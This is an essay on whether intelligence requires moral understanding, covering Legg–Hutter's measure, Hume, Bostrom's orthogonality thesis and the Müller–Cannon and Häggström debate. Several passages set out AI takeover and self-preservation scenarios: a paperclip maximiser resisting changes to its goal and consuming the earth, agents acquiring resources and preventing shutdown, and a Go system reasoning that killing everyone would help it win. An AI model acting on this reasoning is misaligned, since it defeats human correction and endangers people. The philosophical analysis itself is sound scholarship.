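# Can a machine that lacks moral understanding be called intelligent? Culture, tradition and the definition of intelligence

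## The question and the words it turns on

Philosophers have asked whether a machine can be intelligent without moral understanding, as have psychologists, theologians and computer scientists. Some define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, whatever they are, so a poisoner can be as intelligent as a doctor. Others hold that full intelligence includes judging which goals are worth having. Many of them add that people learn to do this only within a culture, a shared practice or a tradition.

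Suppose a company builds a system that proves theorems mathematicians had given up on and can run a large software project for weeks, dividing up the work, writing the code, and finding and fixing its own mistakes. When asked whether it is wrong to torment a dog for fun, it answers yes and adds a paragraph about suffering. But suppose it has no grasp of why cruelty is wrong. It wrote the kind of paragraph people write in reply to that question, and under other instructions it would plan the tormenting as competently as it plans the software. Is this system intelligent?

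AI systems already have the ability described in this story. As of late 2026, they have solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Anyone who denies that they are intelligent has to accept this. It is much harder to establish whether they also lack an understanding of cruelty.

One reply is that the word itself matters little. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) came close to saying so in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion, and predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Agreeing on terms does resolve some of the dispute. If one speaker uses "intelligent" for skill and another for skill combined with good judgment, they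 can use two different words.

Having separate words for intelligence and moral understanding does not settle whether one comes with the other. Perhaps any mind able enough to do mathematics would eventually see what is wrong with cruelty, or perhaps the one ability has no bearing on the other. Much of the worry about very capable AI depends on the answer. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) examine the usual argument that such AI could end humanity and conclude that it needs a different meaning of "intelligence" for each of its two premises.

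Calling something "intelligent" also praises it, and people trust what they praise. On some views the word is a thick concept, meaning that it both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" does. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, warn that the way people describe AI systems influences the roles they let those systems occupy. One such role could be deciding who receives an organ transplant, an example the University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB) used when it reported on a *Nature* paper about testing AI models for moral competence. UAB researcher Joshua May wrote the paper with colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere. A hospital that takes "intelligent" to include judgment might let a system make that decision because it can prove theorems.

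### Three questions that people run together

There are three separate questions about the system in the story: whether it is intelligent, whether its intelligence is like a human's, and whether it is a moral agent, meaning a being whose acts can be right or wrong and whom others can hold responsible for them. People easily mistake a "no" to one of these questions for a "no" to all three.

Animals and children show how the answers can differ. A crow that bends a wire to hook food out of a tube has some intelligence, though not a very human sort, and nobody blames it for theft. A six-year-old thinks in a recognisably human way and carries little responsibility. An adult swindler is intelligent and human, and his victims hold him responsible even if he cares nothing for them. (Whether he would still be responsible if he truly could not grasp what is wrong with fraud is something philosophers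 argue about.)

Freire and colleagues also distinguish moral competence, moral agency and moral status. Moral competence is the capacity to identify and weigh the considerations that matter and reach a fitting judgment. Moral agency adds acting for moral reasons and answering for what one does. Moral status concerns whether others can wrong or harm a being. A newborn baby, for example, has moral status but no moral agency.

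### Human conduct as the yardstick

Turing proposed a game instead of defining thinking. He thought a definition based on ordinary usage would leave the matter to a Gallup poll, which he called absurd. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He expected that in about fifty years a computer could play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes.

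Turing saw that a machine could lose the imitation game even if it did something that deserved to be called thinking, because what it did might be very different from what a man does. He called this objection very strong, and answered only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine turns out to play well. He therefore kept the question of intelligence separate from the question of human-likeness, since success in the game counts in a machine's favour but failure doesn't show that it lacks intelligence.

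Turing's paper mentions morality once, in a list of things that people say no machine will ever do. "Tell right from wrong" appears alongside having a sense of humour, making mistakes and enjoying strawberries and cream. Turing remarked that people seldom support these claims, and he suspected that they were generalising from the crude machines they had seen. His reply shifts the burden of proof to the people making the claims, but it doesn't show that a machine could tell right from wrong.

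The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence from two of the Holy See's departments, objects that a test of this kind is functional, meaning that it rates a system by whether its responses are appropriate, regardless of how the system produces them. It also objects that the test covers only specific intellectual tasks and leaves out moral sensibility, among other things. The first objection is fair, but the second is weaker because Turing chose question and answer so that the interrogator could bring in almost any field of human life, which would allow a question about the dog.

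The other founding definition comes from the computer scientist John McCarthy. In a mailing list titled *People Interested in the Artificial Intelligence Problem*, McCarthy (1956) described the problem as how to get a machine to "behave in ways that would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". The list often circulates with *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), in which McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues gave the field its programme but did not define intelligence. They requested funding for ten men to spend two months at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, working from the conjecture that people can describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

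Both men took human conduct as the standard. McCarthy's wording also makes the answer depend on what people would call intelligent, which brings back the Gallup poll that Turing had rejected. Whether a machine that behaves like a clever but heartless person counts as intelligent in a given community depends on whether people there would call such a person intelligent.

The Dartmouth proposal also briefly discusses culture. In his section, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM wrote that living in a culture gives people procedures for solving many problems, and that originality begins where those procedures run out. He treated culture as a store of methods and did not discuss whether it also teaches people what to aim at.

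### Goals, optimisers and language models

Engineers can judge a system by how well it achieves its goals, without comparing it to humans. This is instrumental intelligence, the ability to find effective ways to reach a given goal, whatever the goal is. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. People mostly want money for what it buys, but if someone wants to be with a friend and has no further purpose in it, that is a final goal.

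Müller and Cannon trace the instrumental notion to classical decision theory, which tells an agent how to choose when it is unsure what will happen. For each action a, the agent takes every possible outcome o, multiplies the probability of that outcome by its utility (a number for how good it is by the agent's own measure), and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Then it picks the action with the highest total. Suppose a delivery program scores a punctual parcel as 10 and a late one as 0. A motorway route that delivers on time nine times in ten has an expected utility of 9, and a coastal route that does so six times in ten has 6, so the program sends the van down the motorway. If the motorway route ends in a street full of children leaving school, that doesn't affect the choice unless someone has included it in the utility function U.

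An optimiser is a system that selects actions because they score highly on a fixed measure. The measure comes from outside the system, and getting better at optimising does not change it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Müller and Cannon quote, describes the standard way of building AI like this: "we build optimising machines, we feed objectives into them, and off they go". The idea dates back to at least 1955, when Marvin Minsky wrote in the Dartmouth proposal that a machine with a criterion of success or failure could learn goal-seeking behaviour by trial and error.

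General intelligence is ability across all the domains in which humans think, and on some views those domains include goals and ethics. Müller and Cannon illustrate this with chess. A chess program looks for the winning move, but an adult playing a small child may decide that winning is not the goal and let the child win, or may stop playing because something more important has come up.

Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, do not fit the picture of an optimiser neatly. Developers train them in stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in enormous quantities of human writing, and after each attempt a procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct fragment slightly more probable. Instruction tuning then trains the model on examples of requests and good replies. Finally, in reinforcement learning from human feedback,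 people compare replies, their preferences become a numerical reward, and further training makes high-scoring replies more likely. According to Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, these stages were enough to solve at least a certain kind of moral reasoning, where researchers had expected to need hand-coded moral theory or some undiscovered equivalent of human moral learning.

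The training procedure is certainly an optimiser, since it adjusts the model to raise a score. The resulting model turns a stretch of text into probabilities for what comes next. When it writes a reply, it need not list possible actions and look up their scores. Reward has shaped its habits, but it does not follow that the model seeks reward. The model also learns from human writing, which contains moral argument from every side. Freire and colleagues note that a model can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints and may have no stable one, so a question about its final goal may have no single answer. Given a goal and the tools to act, a language model can still search for effective plans as an optimiser would, and heavier training by reward on long tasks probably pushes its behaviour further in that direction.

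### Four things that "moral understanding" can mean

The least demanding moral skill is predicting moral verdicts. An anthropologist can learn to predict what a village will condemn without seeing any reason for it. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) object that researchers have mostly tested language models on this skill, using ready-made scenarios in which the morally relevant features are already identified.

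Giving reasons requires more than knowing that something is wrong. *The Role of Affect in Moral Grasp and Understanding* discusses an example from the philosopher Alison Hills, in which a reliable friend, Mary, tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes her. If Mary is right, Eleanor knows that it is wrong but does not yet understand why. On Hills's account, understanding why means being able to follow someone else's explanation, give one in one's own words, and get from the reasons to the conclusion and back.

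Language models are good at producing reasons. Zhu and Lazar asked several to write checklists of what a sound analysis of a moral dilemma should cover, and the leading models' lists captured between 83 and 89 per cent of the considerations in lists written by philosophers. But a good explanation can be copied. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) adopts a distinction between moral performance (giving acceptable answers) and moral competence (giving them for the right reasons). Turing proposed dealing with copying through an oral examination, which shows whether a candidate understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". This works well on a student who has memorised one essay, but it is less reliable for a system trained on more essays than any examiner has read.

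Hills also lists applying reasons to new cases, which is harder to fake. Eleanor may be able to repeat Mary's argument and still have no idea what it implies about testing medicines on animals. Kilov and colleagues add that a competent judge notices when a case needs more information. Not everyone accepts that abilities like these amount to understanding. Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, takes moral understanding to be simply the ability to know right from wrong, and argues that Hills leaves out what people learn from their own experience.

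Philosophers known as sentimentalists think that nobody fully grasps a moral truth without feeling. Someone may know that the sun has 1.3 million times the volume of the earth but take it in only when a friend holds up a football and an apple seed. According to *The Role of Affect in Moral Grasp and Understanding*, guilt and indignation similarly let a person experience an act as wrong. The paper is largely neutral on whether the person must also want to act accordingly. Howard (2018), in *Sentimentalism about Moral Understanding*, argues that acting for moral reasons requires a state that is at least partly non-cognitive, more like a desire than a belief. Hills's account requires no feeling, so if the system in the story could predict, explain and apply, and lacked only the caring, Hills would have grounds to credit it with moral understanding, while a sentimentalist would not.

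### The main positions

Those who define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals call the system in the story intelligent. Many of them accept the orthogonality thesis, which claims that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Müller and Cannon reply that a general intelligence could reflect on its own goals, so the thesis is defensible only for instrumental intelligence. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes reckoning, which is calculation, from judgment, which is deliberation grounded in ethical commitment and responsibility. Judgment in this sense is somewhat like Aristotle's practical wisdom, the ability to see what is good to do in a particular situation.

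Catholic and Islamic thinkers have long treated the intellect as a power directed at truth and goodness. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argues that people learn to reason about what is good by taking part in practices and traditions. A newer proposal is to judge human-likeness by appropriateness, meaning how well an act fits what a community expects of that kind of person in that situation. Psychologists have asked people in different societies whom they call intelligent, and in many places the answers include social and moral qualities. Researchers who test language models disagree about how much moral understanding the results show. Philosophers who grant that a system has no moral understanding still disagree about whether it could be a moral agent.

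## Intelligence as the ability to achieve goals

The best-known attempt to define intelligence without mentioning morality is *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. The paper collects ten definitions of human intelligence from psychologists, and Legg and Hutter looked for what they had in common. Most of the definitions describe someone coping well with surroundings they do not fully know in advance. The psychologist Robert Sternberg defined intelligence as skill in achieving whatever you want in life within your own society, which might mean good grades for one person and a basketball career for another. Doing well implies having a goal, but none of the psychologists specified which goals a person should have. Legg and Hutter therefore left the goal open: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

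The wide range matters as much as the goals. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, but if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reprogrammed it.

### Scoring an agent

Legg and Hutter then turned their sentence into a formula. An agent repeatedly sends an action to an environment, which sends back an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1. The reward takes the place of instructions, as a treat does with a dog. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed and keeps the coins after a correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice after some rounds and change the guess.

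The agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over all the environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen computer, called the reference machine. The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so simple environments count most.

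There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. People asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a more complicated rule produces the same four numbers and then 58. Examiners mark 10 as correct, so ordinary intelligence tests already reward a preference for simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the weights.

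Suppose there are only two environments, X with complexity 2 and Y with complexity 5. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. Agent A earns 0.9 in X and 0.1 in Y, while agent B earns 0.5 in X and 0.9 in Y.

A: (1/4 × 0.9) + (1/32 × 0.1) ≈ 0.228

B: (1/4 × 0.5) + (1/32 × 0.9) ≈ 0.153

A scores higher than B, even though B earned more reward overall, because A did well in the environment that counts for more. Deep Blue gets a very low score for a similar reason. Chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many, and a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward would beat Deep Blue in most of the others.

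The calculation is the same whether the reward is for nursing patients or poisoning them. Legg and Hutter are also unconcerned with what goes on inside the agent. The philosopher John Searle had argued that a system could appear intelligent without understanding anything. They reply that if understanding improves performance somewhere, the score already includes it, and if it never does, it has no practical importance to them. By this reasoning, an agent that understands why it is wrong to torment a dog scores higher only if that understanding increases its reward in some environment.

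### The choice of reference machine

The complexities in the example depend on the reference machine, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Suppose X has complexity 5 and Y has complexity 2 on a second machine.

A: (1/32 × 0.9) + (1/4 × 0.1) ≈ 0.053

B: (1/32 × 0.5) + (1/4 × 0.9) ≈ 0.241

B is now well ahead, although neither agent has changed. Switching machines changes any complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. A few bits make little difference to a total of millions, but this formula uses complexity as an exponent, so a difference of three bits multiplies or divides a weight by eight.

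Legg and Hutter knew that changing the reference machine could change the ranking of agents, but expected the effect to be small for very capable agents and simple machines. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the effect can be very large. For any agent whose behaviour a program can produce, some reference machine puts its score as close to the maximum as you like. This is true even of an agent that does nothing, if the machine puts nearly all the weight on a world that works normally while the agent does nothing and gives no further reward once it does anything else. AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Hutter, gets the highest possible score when the scorer uses AIXI's own reference machine, but on another machine it can score almost zero while other agents score almost 1. Leike and Hutter call the measure "entirely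 subjective".

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that such contrived machines are unnatural, which could be a reason not to choose them, but nobody has found a satisfactory rule for picking out the natural ones. One possible rule is to require a machine that an ordinary computer can imitate with a short program, but someone would then have to decide which computer is ordinary.

This weakens the claim that the definition is free of culture. Legg and Hutter had pointed out that the culture and values of an IQ test's designers influence which problems they include and how much each one counts. They hoped to avoid this influence by including all computable environments and weighting them by complexity. But whoever chooses the reference machine also decides how much each environment counts.

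Calling that choice cultural would overstate the point, since no society's traditions favour a particular reference machine. Leike and Hutter proved that the formula gives no neutral ranking, not that it favours one way of life. Culture becomes a more serious difficulty when ranking agents that will work among people. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents with prior knowledge of Earth do better on Earth than Hutter's universal agent, and that you would not want to ride in a self-driving car operated by the universal agent. Legg and Hutter suspect that humans might not score especially well under the formula, since so much of the brain is specialised for human senses. A ranking useful to people would need to give extra weight to environments full of human language and custom, and somebody would have to decide whose language and customs to include.

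Legg and Hutter describe culture as "a part of the agent's environment". That is true, and it makes doing well in a society one more thing an agent can be good at, but it does not bring morality into the definition. Whichever reference machine is used, an agent's score rises with its reward, whether or not the reward is worth having.

### Hume on reason and desire

The separation of ability from goals is much older than computers. David Hume (1739), in *A Treatise of Human Nature*, argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. He thought that reason works out how ideas are related, as in arithmetic, and discovers what causes what. A merchant adds up his account with someone because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. If he did not care about the debt or anything that depended on it, the sum would not move him to act. The impulse to act comes from a desire, which Hume called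 a passion, and reason only directs it.

Hume's second argument is that a passion cannot be true or false. A belief can be false because it represents the world, but anger, like thirst, represents nothing. He allowed that people can call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a mistake about what exists or leads someone to choose means that won't work. Otherwise, he thought, no preference is contrary to reason, even preferring "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". He said the same of choosing one's own ruin to spare a stranger the slightest discomfort, so he was not defending selfishness.

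Hume also had an explanation for why so many people disagree with him. He thought that people mistake benevolence and kindness to children for reason because these passions are usually calm and cause little stir in the mind. If Hume is right, someone who regards kindness as part of intelligence may have made the same mistake. But this explanation will persuade only readers who already accept that reason and passion are separate. A philosopher who thinks that reason can recognise a good goal will say that people feel this calm when they recognise one.

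### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) applies a narrower version of Hume's separation to machines. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. His orthogonality thesis is that an agent could have more or less any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is, so there could be a brilliant agent that wants only to count the grains of sand on an island.

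The phrase "more or less" allows for some exceptions. A very simple system might not have the memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong (2013) admits that the thesis is false if taken literally. He defends a restricted version, in which highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, provided that the goal doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence and isn't too complex to use. An agent would achieve little if writing down its goal took five planets' worth of material.

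Hume's theory supports the thesis, but Bostrom does not rely on it. Even if Hume was wrong, and anyone who fully grasps a moral truth feels moved to act on it, a machine could be an excellent planner and lack the faculty for grasping moral truths, or have some other desire strong enough to override that motivation. Bostrom takes an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thinks this is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but says the man could still be superb at planning.

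Armstrong gives several arguments that such agents could exist. The easiest case is a program with an explicit utility function, like the delivery program that scores parcels for arriving on time. Its programmers can replace one function with another and the planning will work as before. For other designs, he imagines an "oracle", a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about what different actions would lead to. If someone connected it to a machine of ordinary human ability with a terrible goal, the machine could ask which action would best serve the goal and then take it. Together they would be a superintelligence with a terrible goal. Someone who believes that great intelligence brings moral insight might object that the oracle would refuse to answer. Armstrong answers that any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its own actions, and it would be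 strange if only systems with certain goals could have that skill. This seems right for a system that only predicts, but it is less clear for one that also understands who is asking and why.

The famous illustration of the thesis is a machine that makes paperclips. Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), describes a superintelligence whose only final goal is to manufacture as many as possible. It turns first the earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal. It does not hate anyone. Bostrom later explained the steps in more general terms. Almost any final goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and an agent can do more for its goal if it continues to exist and nobody alters the goal. People could get in the way, and they are also made of usable material. Even a modest goal might not be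 safe. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources in order to check, again and again, that it really had made 32. (Whether a general intelligence would stop to question such a goal is a matter of dispute, and Müller and Cannon think it could.)

The thesis is only about which agents are possible, though the paperclip story is easily mistaken for a forecast. It does not imply that intelligence and good values are unrelated in practice. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes some of the confusion to the name, because many readers take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated", a much stronger claim. Kindness and ability might go together in nearly every machine that people build, and the thesis would still be true if equally able machines with more or less any other final goal were possible. Bostrom says that people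 might deliberately build a superintelligence that values human welfare. In the 2003 paper he adds that a superintelligence could surpass humans in moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of reasoning. He also thinks that a machine that cares only about the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare, but that is a separate claim about engineering and needs its own evidence.

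Some objections to the thesis work only against the stronger claim. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, another post on the same forum, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as saying that anyone who accepts the practical version of the thesis cannot regard education and knowledge as means of moral improvement. That would follow if knowledge never affected conduct, but Hume could agree that it does. If a farmer beats his dog because he believes that animals feel no pain, learning otherwise may stop him if he already dislikes causing pain, but not if he enjoys it.

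More recently, *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) called the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because evolved intelligence is full of values from the start. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a good reason to doubt that intelligence could develop without values. But Legg and Hutter's agents also need a reward to learn from, and a wasp has needs too. The objection shows that a mind must care about something, and the paperclip machine cares about making paperclips.

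### Why leave morality out

Bostrom uses the narrow definition mainly because he wants to know what different systems would do. Whether their conduct would be justified is a separate question, and he warns that focusing on it could make people overlook systems that are morally deficient but still very powerful. Armstrong makes a similar point by noting that nobody expects a cruise missile's trigger to block the explosion because people will die, and asking whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would behave any differently.

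If "intelligent" meant "able and good", the sentence "an intelligent machine would not harm us" would be true by definition, but it would not help us find out which machines are harmless. A company could build a system that plans brilliantly and cares about nobody, and people could reassure themselves that it wasn't really intelligent. Defining intelligence only as the ability to achieve goals makes this danger plain. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), designers who want a system to have good goals must build them in, because such goals will not appear automatically as the system gets smarter.

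The narrow definition also applies to animals and machines. Psychologists compare how well rats and crows learn and remember without deciding whether either has a conscience. They have to choose the goals carefully. Legg and Hutter joke that if success meant having the most offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth.

Ease of measurement is a weaker reason for leaving moral understanding out of the definition of intelligence than it first appears, because a quality can be hard to measure and still be part of intelligence. No computer can calculate the Legg–Hutter score exactly, since there is no general method for finding the shortest program, and Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes a practical test hard to build. Researchers can still run an agent in a large sample of environments and add up its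 rewards without first agreeing on what is right. A test of moral wisdom would be less convenient, because its examiners would have to agree on the answers, or at least on what a good answer looks like.

### The charge of stipulation

A critic may object that this settles nothing. Anyone can define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals and conclude that a machine without moral understanding has it, just as anyone can define a good knife as a sharp one and conclude that a good knife may have no handle.

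Legg and Hutter answer that they took their definition from experts. But they chose ten definitions that they thought had a similar outlook, all from psychologists in France and the United States, so their agreement is not very surprising. One of the ten is by Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test. He called the fundamental faculty "judgement, otherwise called good sense". He seems to have meant practical sense more than conscience, but judgement is broader than collecting reward. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) argues that treating intelligence as purely instrumental is a choice that involves values. One could instead count the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing as a form of intelligence, and try to build machines that can disagree with their designers about final goals.

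Armstrong has a better answer. He suggests that "efficiency" would be clearer than "intelligence", which he thinks has too many connotations, and he keeps the usual term only because it is well established. Put in terms of efficiency, the thesis is that a highly efficient system could have more or less any final goal. This is still a claim about the world, and some people deny it. Armstrong cites the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who argued that every agent is logically committed to respecting the freedom and well-being of all others. If Gewirth is right, and reasoning well enough makes an agent act on that commitment, there could be no supremely efficient torturer.

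Changing the word also affects what seems plausible. Armstrong observes that "all rational beings would follow the same morality" sounds reasonable, while "all superefficient algorithms would accomplish the same task" sounds ridiculous. He takes this as a sign that the first sentence gets its appeal from the connotations of "rational". A critic could reply that "algorithm" and "task" also have connotations, because they suggest a machine that never thinks about what it is doing.

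The objection that this definition of intelligence is only a stipulation therefore fails against the orthogonality thesis, which can be stated without the word "intelligence". The objection has more force against Legg and Hutter's claim that their equation captures machine intelligence "in the broadest reasonable sense". Their definition identifies an ability that the theorem-proving system in the story plainly has, and that matters a great deal to anyone who might get in the system's way. But the definition cannot show that choosing goals well is no part of intelligence, because Legg and Hutter excluded the choice of goals from the start.

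## Whether a general intelligence must be able to question its goals

Müller and Cannon think that people who warn of catastrophe from AI have given too little thought to whether a very able mind would question its own goals. They reconstruct the usual warning as an argument with two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

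Müller and Cannon discuss an argument that superintelligent AI could end humanity. They call its first premise the singularity claim. The second is the orthogonality thesis.

They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. The singularity claim is believable for general intelligence. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and a mind like that might well outwit anyone who tried to turn it off. The orthogonality thesis is believable for instrumental intelligence, which takes its goal as given. An argument whose key word changes meaning halfway proves nothing. (Rivers have banks and banks lend money, but rivers do not lend money.)

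A general intelligence would presumably be good at planning too, but that does not repair the argument. The thesis would then hold for the part of the mind that plans, while the part that thinks about goals might interfere. The argument works only if a single meaning of "intelligence" makes both premises true.

### Four ways out

If "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout, the orthogonality thesis implies that a mind better than ours in virtually every domain could have more or less any goal. But thinking about which goals to pursue is one of those domains. Müller and Cannon point out that someone whose parents raised her to count grains of sand could ask herself whether it was worth doing, and stop. It is unclear why a greater mind couldn't do the same.

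Müller and Cannon consider four possibilities. The machine might be unable to reflect on its goals, or able to but never do so. It might reflect but never revise a goal, or it might revise its goals and go on acting as before. They find all four implausible because humans sometimes reflect on a goal, revise it and act on the new one. The human example proves that a general intelligence can do these things, but not that every general intelligence would.

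### A Go player that thinks of bribery

If "intelligence" means only instrumental intelligence, a machine can be intelligent without being dangerous. The program AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any human, but it threatens nobody because it knows nothing about the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to consider that world. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

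Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved system called AlphaGo+++, which does look beyond the board. In the usual account, it can work out that robbing a bank would pay for a bribe to its opponent, that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. Yet it supposedly never considers that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. It seems arbitrary to them that the machine could see that the electricity supply is relevant to its game but not that its goals are open to question.

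Müller and Cannon consider two extra assumptions that might save the argument. The first is that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing to reflect on. They object that people who warn of extinction could then say only that it is bad according to their own ethics. The second is that the machine would see what is right but not want to do it. They accept that this is possible but think it needs its own defence. They conclude that nobody has yet given a sound argument of this kind, but add that they may be wrong and that powerful planning systems could still do great damage.

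### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) accepts that a superintelligence could reflect on its goals, because by definition it can do whatever we can. He also accepts that it would act on any goal it adopted, because he uses "goal" to mean whatever an AI acts towards. He leaves open how often it would reflect, which may depend on its design. His argument depends on the claim that it would not normally revise its final goal.

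A paperclip maximiser might consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal than making paperclips. It needs a standard to compare the two, and because it hasn't changed its goal yet, that standard is still the number of paperclips. Keeping its current goal would nearly always lead to more paperclips than switching, so the machine will carry on making them however carefully it thinks the matter over.

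Häggström imagines an exception, in which a more powerful AI captures the machine and offers it a choice. If it refuses to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip in reach. If it agrees, the captor will maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10^17 paperclips. The machine rewrites its goal for the sake of the paperclips. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) discusses such cases as counterexamples to a strong form of the thesis, in which more or less any goal can go with any level of intelligence in every environment. They don't refute the weaker form, that each combination is possible in some environment. *AGI Safety Literature Review* gives a less violent case, in which an agent changes its goals so that it will always honour contracts. A machine might do this because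 nobody would deal with it otherwise.

Häggström then turns to the Go player. A thought can be accessible to a machine in two senses. The machine may be able to consider it, or it may be able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could certainly consider whether keeping a promise is better than breaking one, but it might not conclude that it is, perhaps because of its intelligence. Intelligent minds are less likely than stupid ones to believe that the moon is green cheese, because that belief is false. If "better" means "wins more games of Go" to this machine, then it makes no mistake in denying that keeping a promise is better when everything else is equal.

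Häggström therefore suggests that all intelligence is instrumental, since he finds it hard to think of any aspect of it that would not serve some goal. He takes human flexibility about goals as a symptom of confusion. In his view, we don't know clearly what we want, so we try one aim after another and other people can easily influence us. He says the nearest human equivalent of the paperclip machine may be a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin. The addict is an odd example of clear insight, because many addicts wish they did not want the drug, and most people would say this wish shows a better understanding of their situation.

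### A reservation about moral realism

So far "better" has meant "better by the machine's own measure". Häggström admits that the word may also have an objective moral sense. A machine could accept that killing everyone breaks the Ten Commandments and still not care. For such knowledge to change its conduct, three things would have to be true: objective moral truths exist (moral realism), a sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels such an agent to act accordingly (a strong form of moral internalism). Häggström calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He doubts it, but says that most of his argument fails if it is true.

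People might not be safe even then. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion of the possibility that the true morality demands as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence that obeyed this morality would turn matter into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram, which is unlikely to be human brains. Müller and Cannon also think a superintelligent being might find some arguments for human extinction convincing, though they do not advocate extinction themselves.

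A 2020 survey reported in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) gives some indication of how likely the Tall Order is. About 65 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, while about 41 per cent favoured internalism and 45 per cent rejected it. Dung adds that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the two groups probably overlap less than chance would suggest. Many internalists also accept much less than Häggström demands. They hold only that moral judgments motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and that other motives can outweigh moral ones.

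### Does every agent have one final goal?

Häggström's argument about paperclips assumes that the machine has one fixed goal. Such a machine has nothing else to judge that goal by, but a person usually has several attachments. A surgeon who wants fame and loves her children can ask how each affects the other, and may give up on fame, without needing a standard from outside her own concerns. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (2020) describes a similar objection by the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig, who thinks that much of the debate wrongly assumes a fixed final goal. He thinks a fully autonomous agent could change its goals in light of its values.

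The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine could not simply see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that switched for this reason would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. But one could say this about any change of mind, so none could count as evidence against stable final goals. Häggström concedes that his answer is somewhat circular, and that humans may not have final goals at all. His answer is convincing for a machine whose designers have given it one explicit measure, but less so for general intelligence as such.

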